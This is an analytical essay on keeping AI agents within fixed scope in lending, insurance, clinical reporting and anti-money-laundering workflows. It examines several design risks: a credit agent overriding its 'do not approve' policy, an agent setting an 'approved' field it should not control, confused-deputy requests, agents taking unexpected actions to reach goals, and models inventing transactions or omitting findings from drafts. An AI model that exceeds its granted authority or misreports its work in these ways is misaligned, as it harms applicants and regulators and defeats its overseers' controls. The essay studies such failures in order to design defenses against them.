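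They also removed individual guards in controlled runs. Without a check that the diagnostic data contained anything useful, the model received an empty input and invented a memory leak. Without another check, a workflow for app crashes named a nonexistent file as the cause. These runs changed only the enforcement, which makes them better ablations than the one on travel planning. But the paper doesn't report the number of runs or a failure rate, so the runs show that guards can stop such errors, but not how often.

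### Isolating what each step sees

Many agents pass the whole conversation from one step to the next. If the seventh step goes wrong, a reviewer has trouble telling which earlier material influenced it. In *NormCode*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a workflow language that avoids this problem. Several of them work at Psylens AI, which develops the language.

In NormCode, each step has to declare its inputs, and the orchestrator passes it nothing else. Suppose one step summarises a contract and the next assesses the risk from the summary alone. If the assessment misses a penalty clause, a reviewer can open the stored input and check whether the summary mentioned the clause. If it didn't, the summary caused the error. This isolation also means the second step can't detect what the summary left out, so people have to choose carefully what each step passes on. Isolation limits only the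 data a step receives, and the model can still use what it learned in training.

NormCode gives every step a fixed number, such as 1.3.2, and separates steps that call a model from those that only move or combine data. A reviewer can therefore see which steps relied on a model's output. The compiler also translates the plan into plain English so a lawyer or doctor can check it before it runs.

*NormCode Canvas*, a follow-up by Guan, Li and Wang (2026), describes four workflows in use, in which 60–70% of the steps needed no model. One workflow edits software by reading the files, planning a change, making the edit and checking the result. The editing step receives the planned change but not the raw files from the reading step.

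Declared inputs also reduce the work of making corrections, because the orchestrator can trace which later steps depend on a value. In the burst-pipe claim, a handler who corrected the loss date from 4 March to 3 April would need to rerun the policy comparison, the calculation and the letter, but not the extraction of the invoice amount.

The record is weaker when a step uses a pointer, such as a file path, instead of the data itself. NormCode uses pointers to avoid carrying large documents through every step, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the saved state then contains only the pointer. If someone later replaces the file, a reviewer will know which file the step opened but not what the file contained at the time. A regulated firm would need to keep an unchangeable copy of each version of the file.

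Guan and colleagues ran two tests of the original language:

- In the first, a plan of about 25 steps added pairs of numbers digit by digit, in base 10 and other bases. It was correct on every test, with numbers of up to 150 digits. But Python ultimately did the calculation, so the test shows that the plan carried digits correctly from step to step. It doesn't show that isolation makes a language model reason better.
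- In the second, NormCode ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps and produced the expected files. This shows that the language can express a long process with loops and conditions, but gives no error rate.

Neither test compared NormCode with a version that shares the whole conversation, and the paper leaves comparisons with other methods to future work. *NormCode Canvas* claims only that the workflows are easier to inspect and revise, not that their results are better. The case for isolation therefore depends mainly on the record it leaves. The gain that Nandi and colleagues found from shortening the tool list is only indirect evidence that isolation improves accuracy, because they reduced the choice of tools, not the data.

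### Writing and maintaining the blueprint

Someone who understands both the procedure and programming has to write the blueprint or at least check it. A model can draft the code in advance, as in XY-Corp's method. In Alibaba's system, the model works from a plain description and people then correct its draft. Alibaba's programs are fairly short, with 87 lines for leave requests, 290 for app crashes and 332 for memory failures.

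More than 90% of the 53 internal workflows passed within five rounds of dialogue between a person and the drafting agent. A workflow passed if its code ran and met its own checks on a trial task, and a reviewer approved it. One trial task is weak evidence of how a workflow handles rare cases. Some of the remaining workflows failed because the business rules contradicted each other, and the people responsible had to settle the contradiction before anyone could write the program. An unconstrained agent might have hidden the contradiction by following one rule in some cases and the other rule in the rest.

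A bank or insurer has to keep updating its blueprints because its rules and forms change regularly. Each change requires someone to find the affected steps, edit the code and test it again. Qiu and colleagues describe writing a blueprint as a one-time effort, which is too optimistic for these firms, and they don't report how much work maintenance takes. NormCode also takes extra work to write and maintain. A three-step process that takes ten lines of Python can take 30 in NormCode, and manual edits can break the links between steps. Guan and colleagues advise against using it for simple tasks with one or two model calls, or where users need an immediate answer.

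For some tasks, no one can write the procedure in advance. Qiu and colleagues found this on ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated experiments. The Source Code Agent solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13, but both failed on several kinds of task that required discovery, such as growing plants and working out how traits are inherited. Qiu and colleagues conclude that general agents remain better suited to open-ended or rapidly changing problems.

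Even a well-defined procedure won't cover every case. In the app-crash workflow, one type of crash has no diagnostic steps, so the program stops and reports that it found none. If the program cannot match a crash to a known source file, it sends the case to a person instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible. Qiu and colleagues report that false alarms fell from about 30% of tickets to 8%, and attribute the drop to this rule and a similar check on the code changes that might have caused the crash. They do not report how many cases went to people as a result, which a firm would need to know to plan its staffing.

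A case that enters the wrong branch is more dangerous because the program keeps running. Suppose an insurer's program sends fire and storm claims to specialists and treats every other cause as a water leak. It would then process a theft claim under the rules for leaks without raising an error. The programmer can prevent this by listing the causes that count as leaks and sending any remaining claims to a claims handler.

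## Why the agent that checks credit may not approve the loan

A lender could let one AI agent assess an applicant's finances, approve the loan and pay out the money. In a workflow of single-function modules, the agent that assesses the applicant has no authority to approve the loan. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) shows how to build this separation with CUGA FLO, open-source software that adds language models to an existing workflow. Fournier and Limonad, who both work at IBM and the University of Haifa, describe their own system. They trace two loan applications through it but don't measure how often it works, so the example explains the design but doesn't show that it is reliable.

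### One application, step by step

In CUGA FLO, the orchestrator is a workflow engine that holds a chart of the tasks and branches and calls a model only at marked points. A task agent carries out a task, a decision agent chooses a branch, and a flow agent can intervene between steps. Each agent has a policy, a text file that states what it may and may not do.

The loan process has three tasks: checking credit, giving the loan and sending a rejection. The credit agent has to return a score between 0 and 1. Its policy specifies how much each part of the applicant's finances counts, and then adds "Do not approve or reject." Suppose someone applies to borrow 20,000. With invented marks for each part, the score is:

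| Part of the assessment | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | 0.80 | 0.280 |
| Debt relative to income | 30% | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Length of credit history | 15% | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Mix of credit types | 10% | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 10% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Credit score | | | 0.585 |

The engine stores the score and moves to the branch, which has one path to the loan and one to the rejection. Code tests whether the score is above 0.6 and selects the rejection path, and the software confirms that this is one of the branch's two paths. The engine then starts the agent that writes the rejection, so the agent that gives out loans never runs.

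An application that passes the threshold goes through one more check. In one of the paper's two examples, applicant 4321 scores 0.82, so the code selects the loan path. The flow agent then reads a policy that lists the applicant as subject to a regulatory restriction and redirects the case to the rejection task. Because the check applies only on the loan path, it can turn an approval into a rejection but not the reverse.

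The flow agent has seven possible interventions. The settings for the loan process permit three of them: continuing, jumping to another task and ending the process. They prohibit swapping two tasks or skipping the next one, and don't cover adding or removing a task. Software outside the model checks each proposed intervention against these settings and replaces a prohibited one with a safe default. Fournier and Limonad suggest continuing as the default, but that isn't safe when the process leads to a loan. If the flow agent tried to stop a loan by skipping the payment task, the software would block the skip and the engine would grant the loan. A lender should make the default a pause for human review.

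### When the credit agent returns "approve"

Fournier and Limonad do not work through a case in which the credit agent ignores its policy. Their description of the software implies that the result would depend on what else the agent returns.

If the agent writes "approve" and also returns the score of 0.585, the applicant still gets a rejection because the code at the branch reads only the number. The word stays in the task's stored results but has no effect on this case.

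If the agent writes "approve" and returns no score, the code has nothing to compare. CUGA FLO then calls a model to choose the branch. That model receives the results of earlier tasks, including the word "approve", and may select the loan path. The software would accept this choice, because it checks that the path is one of the two known branches but doesn't test whether the choice is justified. The credit agent's "approve" could therefore get the loan approved. An input/output contract would prevent this, because the engine could reject any credit check without a number between 0 and 1, and send the case to a person if a second attempt also failed.

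The check on large loans has a similar weakness. The policy requires a score above 0.75 for loans of more than 50,000, but the code still uses 0.6 and leaves the stricter threshold to the model. If an applicant with a score of 0.66 wants to borrow 60,000, they pass the check in code, and the loan is refused only if the model applies the policy correctly. A second comparison in code would take less compute and be more reliable. At Level 1 of Shanghooshabad's scale, code makes every such comparison, so CUGA FLO gives models more control over the path than a strict single-function workflow does.

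The loan agent's policy requires it to confirm that a field called `approved` is true before it pays out, but the published traces don't show which step sets this field. The agents share one store of variables, and Fournier and Limonad describe no check on which variables each agent may change, so the credit agent might be able to set `approved` to true. The engine would still have to reach the loan path before any money moved, but the field would be poor evidence that anyone with authority had approved the loan.

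*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a related failure called the confused deputy. An agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. The report recommends checking authority again at every privileged action instead of accepting an earlier agent's output as proof. In the loan process, the payment system could read the branch from the engine's own record instead of the shared field.

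### An instruction and a missing permission

The model will probably follow the instruction "Do not approve or reject", but nothing forces it to. Fournier and Limonad acknowledge that the software cannot directly control whether an agent's reasoning follows its policy, especially when the input is complex or ambiguous.

Withholding a permission restricts the agent even if the model ignores its instructions. If the credit agent has no access to the payment system, and the engine takes only a score from its output, writing "approve" has no effect. A lender can also test permissions more easily than it can test whether the model follows instructions. A member of staff can log in with the agent's credentials and try to pay out a loan. If the payment system rejects the attempt, it will reject the agent's attempts too, whatever the prompt. To test whether the model follows an instruction, the lender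 would have to try many different inputs and could still miss the one that makes it fail.

The instruction is still useful because it specifies what kind of answer the model should produce, so the engine has to reject fewer outputs. But the lender shouldn't rely on it to protect the money.

### Reasons for setting the limits outside the model

Banks have long separated the person who proposes a transaction from the person who approves it, so that one dishonest or careless employee can't complete a harmful transaction alone. Reid and colleagues list this separation among the practices that organisations can extend to agents. It is weaker if both agents are built on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. A comparison in code avoids this problem, but it can't detect a wrong score either. In the loan process, the separation stops the credit agent from approving a loan on its own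 initiative, but it protects the lender much less from a bad credit check.

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to verify customers for a US consumer credit product. At first the agents' tools ran under general service accounts with far more access than any single task needed. Nobody had found any misuse, but the extra access still counted as a failing in access reviews because no job role justified it. Guda et al. conclude that a regulated firm has to be able to show not just that an agent stayed within its task, but that it could not have exceeded it.

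CUGA FLO restricts agents' access to data less than it restricts their actions. Every agent receives the current state of the case, its history and a summary of the process. This helps an agent understand the case, but the credit agent doesn't need most of it to calculate a score. NormCode's rule that each step receives only its declared inputs would be closer to least privilege.

Fixed decision scope also helps with accountability. A lender that refuses a loan may have to tell the applicant the real reasons. When one agent retrieves documents, another summarises them and a third combines the results, Guda and colleagues found it hard to say which of them had made the decision. When a branch has a published threshold, the lender can say that the applicant scored 0.585 and needed more than 0.6, but it still has to explain the 0.585. The policy in the CUGA FLO example, which the paper abbreviates,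 has the agent store only the final score, so a lender should add the five marks to the contract.

The remaining reason is that a model may not stay within its task. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026), an opinion article in American Banker, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action to reach its goal, and that a bank may struggle to notice this in real time. A module that can only return a number has far fewer opportunities to overstep than a general agent. But lenders regularly replace their models, and a new version may follow instructions differently. A permission that the payment system enforces stays the same when the model changes.

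### A model that plans within permitted capabilities

Guda and colleagues propose a looser design, in which a model makes a plan for each case. It chooses which tools to use and in what order, but only from an approved set. Five rules apply to every case:

- Every action carries the same case number.
- An agent uses only the capabilities that its role and workflow allow.
- Any action that depends on a policy uses the version currently in force.
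- The model receives selected fields with personal data removed, and never the raw documents.
- A reviewer can reconstruct the whole basis of the decision from the case number.

The rule on capabilities has a simple formal version. For every tool call $e$ in a case,

$$\text{capability}(e) \in \text{Allowed}(\text{role}(e), \text{workflow}(e))$$

Before each call, software checks that the agent is authorised, that the data may leave the controlled environment, and that the policy is valid. If a check fails, the case goes to a person. The software records each call before making it. After the model decides, the software rebuilds the evidence from the log and saves the decision only if the record is complete.

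Such an agent could check an applicant's credit and identity in either order, but it couldn't pay out a loan without permission to use the payment system. However, the rules don't ensure that it runs every required check. The test for a complete record requires at least one tool call, a policy and a decision, but doesn't specify which tools must be called, so an agent that checked an applicant's identity and skipped the credit bureau could pass. The lender would need an additional gate, like the one that blocks an approval until every mandatory result for a business customer is on file.

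Guda and colleagues prove that the software reports a complete record exactly when all five rules hold. They assume that every tool call and model call goes through the checks, that the lists of permissions are correct, and that nobody can alter the log. They also state that a complete record can contain a wrong decision, and that an agent can use a permitted tool for an improper purpose without breaking any of the rules.

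They argue that limiting an agent's tools also increases the number of cases a firm can process. If an outside service $j$ accepts $R_j$ calls an hour and each case needs $d_j$ of them, the number of cases per hour is at most

$$\min_j \frac{R_j}{d_j}$$

If a credit bureau accepts 600 calls an hour and each case needs two, the firm can process at most 300 cases an hour. Removing unnecessary tools saves the calls an agent would have made to them, but the rule on capabilities does not limit how often the agent calls a permitted tool. If the agent called the bureau four times per case, the maximum would fall to 150 cases an hour without the agent breaking the rule, so the firm would need a separate limit on the number of calls.

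### What the live system achieved

Guda and colleagues ran a customer-verification system that followed a fixed order of steps rather than letting a model plan freely. It checked the identity documents, retrieved data from the credit bureau, determined which bank-transfer policy applied, and then decided whether the customer needed extra verification. About four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week. Under the earlier process, which combined rules with manual work, the median case took two to three days.

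This is evidence that a fixed sequence of agents can be fast, but it does not show how well a planning model would do. Guda and colleagues give no error rate, so readers can't tell whether the quicker decisions were as accurate. They report on their own deployment, whose records are confidential. The figure also leaves out roughly one in nine applicants, who could not enter the process because they lacked a working phone number or email address for two-factor authentication. Of every 100 applicants, about 71 would have had a result on the same day, 18 would have gone to a reviewer, and 11 could not have been approved.

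Permissions alone are not enough, as one failure shows. The compliance team removed the extra verification requirement for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents could not use the new policy file until a member of staff approved it. Until then, the agents kept asking these applicants for verification that was no longer required. The monitoring raised no alarm because every tool call was permitted, and internal auditors found the problem later. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a new version of a policy is waiting for approval.

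Auditors also found that the agents' logs could not be matched to individual customers. The team solved this by requiring the case number in every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every existing tool. Firms can avoid that work by putting the case number in the contract before they build the tools.

### Freedom inside a fixed step

Zafin, a company that makes software for banks, takes another approach with its AIOS platform. People fix the order of the steps and the position of the gates, but the agent decides how to carry out each step. It must finish each step with the required evidence, such as test results or a record of what it changed. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap et al., 2026) describes the platform and reports results from its use inside the company. All six authors work for Zafin, which has a commercial interest in the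 findings.

Each agent has its own identity in the staff directory, limited permissions and restricted access to outside systems. People can review the work when it comes in, after the agent plans it and when the agent has a result. If a task is ambiguous, the agent can ask a question, and the work pauses until someone answers.

Despite the paper's title, the case is about programming, not financial decisions. Zafin used AIOS on 49 change requests for two of its own products. Developers estimated that AIOS saved 38% of the work on a pricing system (30 requests) and 76% on a tool for negotiating deals with clients (19 requests), or 53% overall. People had to intervene an average of 2.9 times per request.

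These are estimates of how long the work would have taken without AIOS, and team leaders then reviewed them. Nobody did the same request both with and without AIOS. The study didn't measure code quality or maintainability, and both the platform and the products changed while the study was running. Daya and colleagues call the results descriptive and don't claim that AIOS caused the savings.

The study also reports that the controls remained in place for every request, but not how often an agent tried to exceed its permissions or how often a gate stopped an error. Without those numbers, or a comparison with agents outside the fixed workflow, it can't show how much protection the workflow provided.

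| Design | Who orders the steps | What the model may choose | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan process of Fournier and Limonad | People, although a flow agent can redirect a case | The credit score, and the branch in some cases | None |
| Planning design of Guda and colleagues | A model, for each case | Which permitted tools to use, and when | None |
| Live system of Guda and colleagues | People | How to interpret data within a fixed sequence | Four in five cases resolved on the same day |
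| Zafin's platform | People | How to carry out each step | Estimated 53% less effort, in programming |

Zafin's design would be riskier for a credit check than for programming. A credit agent that chose its own method might check three records for one applicant and five for another, and score people with the same finances differently. Mistakes would also be harder to notice than in code, because a lender may not learn for years that a score was wrong.

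### A claim that nobody refused

The main objection to narrow decision scope is that a module can determine the outcome of a case without making the formal decision. In the loan example, if the credit agent had given the applicant a mark of 0.50 instead of 0.40 for debt relative to income, the score would have been 0.615 and the code would have selected the loan path. The agent has no authority to approve loans, but its judgement on one of five marks determined the result. The extracted facts in XY's GLP-1 example can determine the result in the same way.

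Responsibility is harder to trace when several modules contribute to the outcome. In *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, Bolton (2026) uses an insurance claim that passes through several agents to ask where the consequential decision happened. Bolton is an executive at UiPath, which sells automation software and so has an interest in firms worrying about this, but the question is a good one.

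In an invented example, a woman claims for storm damage to her roof. One module flags the claim as possible fraud because she bought the policy only six weeks earlier. A routing module sends flagged claims to the investigators, who are five weeks behind. Another module drafts a letter asking for photographs of the roof from before the storm, and code closes any claim that gets no reply within 30 days. She has no such photographs and doesn't reply, so the claim closes and she has to pay for the roof herself. No module had the authority to refuse the claim, and nobody at the insurer decided that the policy didn't cover the damage.

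The effect could be large without appearing in the insurer's statistics. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and flags 500, of which 400 are honest. If 15% of the honest claimants don't send the extra documents, 60 people lose a valid claim. A rule that a person must approve every refusal would protect none of them, because the system records their claims as closed rather than refused.

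Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. A better log would be of limited help, because the flag, the queue and the letter it recorded would each look correct.

The objection is a strong argument against the idea that a narrow role prevents a module from deciding anything, but a much weaker one for giving the whole claim to one agent. That agent could also flag the claim, ask for photographs and let the deadline pass, and the insurer might have fewer recorded steps to examine. Insurers that employ only people have the same problem when the fraud team and the payments team each follow their own rules.

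Reid and colleagues also found, in consultations with companies, that tightly scoped systems usually pass a case from one agent to the next with its full original context, which they think leaves little room for misunderstandings between agents. They may be right, but no misunderstanding occurred in the roof claim.

### An owner and tests for the whole process

An insurer can start by defining a decision as any output that stops a payment, delays it for more than a set number of days or closes the case, whatever the module is called. In the roof claim, a missed deadline would then send the file to a claims handler instead of closing it.

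The company can also name one person who is responsible for the whole process. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning this responsibility in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single decisive agent after something goes wrong. If each module has a separate owner, the owner of the fraud module may check only that its flags are accurate enough, and the owner of the letters may check only that they go out on time. An owner of the whole process would answer for how many honest customers receive their money and how long they wait. That person needs more than the title. They need figures that follow each claim from start to finish, and the authority to change the fraud threshold, extend the deadline or stop the workflow.

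Tests of individual modules can also miss the problem, since agents that are safe alone can combine into an unsafe system. Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system in a controlled environment first, then in more realistic conditions. They suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as a corrupted output or a slow response, to see whether the rest of the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Mills (2026) reports in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* that Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the decision-automation vendor Taktile, also thinks financial firms still need rules, testing and human review where judgement matters.

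In the roof claim example, the insurer could run several hundred past claims with known correct outcomes through the whole workflow, checking the final payment and waiting time as well as each module's output. It could then rerun the same claims without the fraud flag. If many claims that had closed without payment were now paid, the flag would in effect be a decision and would need its own gate.

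The insurer also has to remove outputs in combination, as in any ablation, because a second module might have requested the photographs anyway. It needs to test at normal volumes too, because a few hundred claims in an otherwise empty system won't produce a five-week queue.

Extra reviews take up staff time, and Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. The added work would be modest in the invented example. If 80 of the 100 dishonest claimants also failed to send documents, a handler would review 140 closures a year out of 10,000 claims. The review would help the 60 honest claimants only if the handler examined the claim itself rather than just confirming that the deadline had passed.

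## Document generation for clinical studies and suspicious-activity reports

Regulators and investigators act on what they read, so a module that drafts documents can affect decisions about a medicine or a bank account even if it has no authority over either. A clinical study report describes a trial's methods and results for the regulators assessing a drug. A suspicious-activity report (SAR) alerts the authorities to a possible financial crime. Code can check most of the numbers in both documents, but it is much worse at detecting a misleading conclusion or a missing finding. Firms therefore rely on human reviewers, who also miss errors.

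### Who answers for each document

The sponsor, usually the drug company behind the trial, submits the clinical study report. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a highly structured document that follows an international format called ICH E3. The sponsor remains responsible for the report when AI writes it. Crystal Allard of Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, told Friett in *Who's accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that Veeva's customers are fully responsible for submitting correct data. If the report omits or obscures a side effect, a regulator could approve a drug that it would otherwise have restricted or refused.

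In the United States, banks and other financial institutions file SARs electronically with FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) summarises the requirements. The institution has 30 days to file after first detecting the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report gives a compliance officer's contact details and includes a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. Late or incomplete reports can lead to severe penalties, and a false statement could lead the police to investigate an innocent customer.

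### Drafting in ten minutes

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk drafts clinical study reports with NovoScribe, a system that uses Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's customer story *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, NovoScribe retrieves source material and combines it with expert-approved wording and trial-specific values. Staff then review and approve the draft. Anthropic does not explain which sources each part of the system may use, or what checks run before a person reads the draft.

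Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested AutoIND in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*. AutoIND drafts the summaries of laboratory and animal studies that a company sends to the US Food and Drug Administration before first giving a drug to people. Software extracts the text of each study and assigns it to a section, and a model then writes the summary from prompts that follow the company's style guide. Some of the researchers work for Weave, which sells AutoIND, and the others work for Takeda, the drug company that supplied two old applications for the test.

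Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, collected companies' claims about such systems, including one from Merck:

| System | Time before | Time with AI | What the new time covers | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, study reports | Over 10 weeks | 10 minutes | Producing the document | None |
| Merck, study reports | 180 hours | 80 hours | A first draft that people have fully reviewed | Half as many errors |
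| AutoIND, first application | About 100 hours | 3.7 hours | An unedited first draft | Scores from one assessor |
| AutoIND, second application | About 100 hours | 2.6 hours | An unedited first draft | Scores from one assessor |

All these figures come from companies that use or sell the tools. Baser found no independent replication and no comparison with people doing the same work at the same time. AutoIND's times were measured, but Takeda's writers estimated the 100 hours. Novo Nordisk's baseline is also uncertain, since wallstreetcn's *Novo-Nordisk A/S* (2025) gives it as about 15 weeks.

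Merck's figure is the most useful of the four because it includes human review. It implies a saving of 56%, compared with 96–97% for AutoIND's unedited drafts. The effect on a drug's schedule is smaller still. Certara, another software vendor, says writing a study report usually takes four weeks of the average 83 days between the final trial data and an approved report. If AI cut the four weeks by 90%, the report would be ready about 25 days sooner, a saving of 30% of the 83 days.

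Peer-reviewed evidence on accuracy comes from a competition that Pfizer ran in 2023, when the best model available to most entrants was GPT-3.5. Six technology companies developed systems using past study reports, then had 24 hours to write the safety sections of 22 others. Landman and colleagues found that the entries differed little in how many words and numbers they shared with the original reports. They differed most in factual accuracy (whether the tables supported each claim), so a draft that resembles an approved report can still be wrong.

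Some entrants let people correct the data that software had extracted from tables, which made the data much more accurate. This is a good reason to have people check extracted data before an agent writes about it.

### One sentence and the cells behind it

In an invented trial, 240 patients take a new drug and 120 take a placebo. The report needs a sentence on adverse events, which are medical problems that occur during the trial, whether or not the drug causes them. The drafting module receives this table:

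| Row | Adverse event | Drug (240 patients) | Placebo (120 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 156 (65.0%) | 76 (63.3%) |
| 2 | Serious | 18 (7.5%) | 4 (3.3%) |
| 3 | Led the patient to stop treatment | 24 (10.0%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| 4 | Liver injury | 5 (2.1%) | 0 (0.0%) |

It writes: "Adverse events occurred in 156 of 240 patients (65.0%) on the drug and 76 of 120 (63.3%) on placebo." The contract also requires it to return the row and column of the cell behind each number. A gate in code then makes three checks:

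1. It opens each cell and confirms that the number in the sentence matches.
2. It recomputes the percentages from the counts, as $100 \times 156/240 = 65.0$ and $100 \times 76/120 = 63.3$.
3. It tests the table itself. For example, the number of patients with a serious event cannot exceed the number with any event.

If the model had written 56.0%, the gate would have rejected the sentence. But it would accept a sentence that says adverse events occurred in 18 of 240 patients (7.5%) and cites row 2, because the numbers match their cell and the percentage is right, even though row 2 counts only serious adverse events. To catch this error, the contract needs a field that names the measure, so that code can compare it with the row's label.

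A firm may not need a language model to write such a regular sentence. *Optimizing Clinical Study Report Development Through Lean Authoring* describes older systems that use fixed rules to turn structured data into predefined text. Code that inserts the numbers directly into an approved sentence does not introduce transcription errors.

*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that uses the same division of work to check a trial's tables. Its developers work at the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb. A language model can interpret a table's labels, but only code does the arithmetic and decides whether a number is wrong. Each finding includes the expected value, the observed value and a link to the source.

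The researchers generated tables for ten synthetic cancer trials and planted 15 errors in each set. When the labels matched the wording in the rules, code found every error. When the researchers reworded some labels, code that looked for exact matches found an average of 53%, while the version with a language model found 99%. The model helped by recognising which check applied to each row. However, the rules already covered every kind of error the researchers planted, so the 99% is weak evidence of how many errors PROVE would find in a real report.

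### True numbers and a misleading conclusion

Suppose the drafting module instead writes, "The drug was well tolerated, with adverse events in 65.0% of patients compared with 63.3% on placebo." Both percentages pass the gate. But the sentence omits that serious events were more than twice as common on the drug, that patients on it were more than twice as likely to stop treatment, and that all five liver injuries occurred in that group. The gate can't detect these omissions, and it can't check "well tolerated" because no table cell corresponds to those words.

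Code can close part of this gap. The contract could require every safety summary to report deaths, serious events and patients who stopped treatment. Code could also list each row in which the two groups differ by at least two percentage points. In the example, it would list rows 2, 3 and 4, the three rows the draft omits. But a real table may have hundreds of rows, and many would differ by chance, so a medical expert still has to judge which differences matter. A draft could also satisfy both rules by mentioning the liver injuries once, after several pages on mild headaches.

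AutoIND's drafts show that omissions and poor emphasis occur in practice. An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts in seven categories, as a percentage of the maximum marks. Correctness was above 89% in every section. In the toxicology summaries, completeness was 32% for one application and 59% for the other, and emphasis was 6.7% and 37%. The drafts described methods at length and gave too little weight to the most important results. They were also three to five times too long, which makes it easier for a reviewer to miss something.

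Eser and colleagues report that the drafts contained no critical errors, but their findings make this doubtful. They define a critical error as one likely to change a regulator's view of a drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their two examples are omitting a mandatory analysis of the doses prepared for a study and misreporting the highest dose that causes no observed harm. The drafts omitted the mandatory analysis every time, and they assigned no-harm doses to test-tube studies, where the measure doesn't apply. The assessor may have thought that neither mistake would have misled a regulator, but Eser and colleagues do not explain why these errors weren't counted as critical.

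In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) found a different main weakness, unsupported claims, in trial summaries for doctors, patients and insurers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 trials, with instructions to use only the trial record. One person scored 51 outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the worst average, 1.55, compared with 2.71 for selective reporting, so the instruction evidently didn't work well. Giving the models related research abstracts raised an automated faithfulness score by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

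Omissions were the clearer problem in hospital discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital. Clinicians rated the summaries without knowing whether AI or a physician had written them. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians' summaries. A firm that checked only whether a draft's contents were accurate would miss most of this difference.

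### The division of work in a suspicious-activity report

Naik and colleagues first tried giving GPT-4 and Claude 3 the raw case data and asking for a narrative. The models did reasonably well on simple cases, but on complicated ones they invented transactions and contacts, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as long as the models had saved. The researchers then built Co-Investigator AI, which divides the work:

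| Module | What it uses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy guard | Case data | Data with sensitive details masked |
| Crime-type detection | Masked case data and historical patterns | Likely types of crime, with confidence scores |
| Planning | Those types and the investigator's input | A choice of which agents to run |
| Seven specialist agents | Transactions, customer messages, locations and other case data | Findings on one kind of risk each |
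| External intelligence | News, sanctions lists and official warnings | Outside information about the case |
| Narrative | The findings and outside information | A draft with the masked details restored |
| Compliance validation | The draft, the case data, the findings and stored rules | Warnings for the investigator |

The validation module checks the amounts, dates and identities in the draft against the original case data, and looks for discrepancies between the draft and the specialist agents' findings. An investigator then edits the narrative. By design, the system has no option to approve a draft without review.

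This design is less constrained than a strict single-function workflow because its planning module chooses which specialist agents run on each case. The external intelligence agent also selects its sources as it works. A bank could limit that selection by specifying a list of sources for each type of crime.

The validation module may not detect an omission caused by the choice of agents. In a hypothetical case, a man receives 14 payments from strangers, totalling $61,300, and sends nearly all of the money abroad within a day. The planning module runs the agents for payment volume and country risk but not the one that reads messages. The draft reports the payments correctly but omits a message in which the man tells the bank that his new employer asked him to forward the money. He therefore looks like a willing launderer, though he may have been deceived. The validation module finds no mismatch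 between the draft and the agents' findings, because no agent read the message.

The orchestrator could prevent this by running every specialist agent on every case, at a higher cost. It would cost less to have code compare the types of data in the file with the agents that ran, and tell the investigator that no agent has analysed the messages.

### A rating is not a time saving

Naik and colleagues report that the drafts were 70% complete and saved investigators about 61% of their time, but they did not measure time. Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The 61% is the average efficiency rating, 3.06, divided by 5, and the 70% is the average completeness rating, 3.52, divided by 5. By this method, even the lowest possible efficiency rating would count as a 20% time saving. The module that detects unusual locations was rated 5, or 100%, which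 they call "perfect accuracy", although a high rating does not show that the module found every unusual location.

FinCEN estimates that the final stages of a report take 25 to 315 minutes, depending on the case. Because this range is so wide, measuring how much time the system saves would require comparing similar cases with and without AI drafts.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a later system that explains alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. A separate model scores each account, and a language model explains the score in words. Analysts had found charts of the factors behind a score slow to interpret. They reported that the written explanations helped them decide faster whether an alert needed further investigation.

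These reports are evidence that the text is useful, but not that it is accurate. The paper also cites research in which over 90% of non-experts found such explanations convincing. But if the score is wrong, an analyst may be slower to question a fluent explanation than a confusing chart.

### How much reviewers miss

Lu and colleagues also tested people on the tables with planted errors and reworded labels. Seven biostatisticians each checked the tables for one synthetic trial. They had to spend at least 15 minutes, and the researchers encouraged them to continue for up to 45 more. They could use statistical software but no AI. On average they found 47% of the planted errors (range 20% to 67%). About 47% of the problems they marked were not planted errors.

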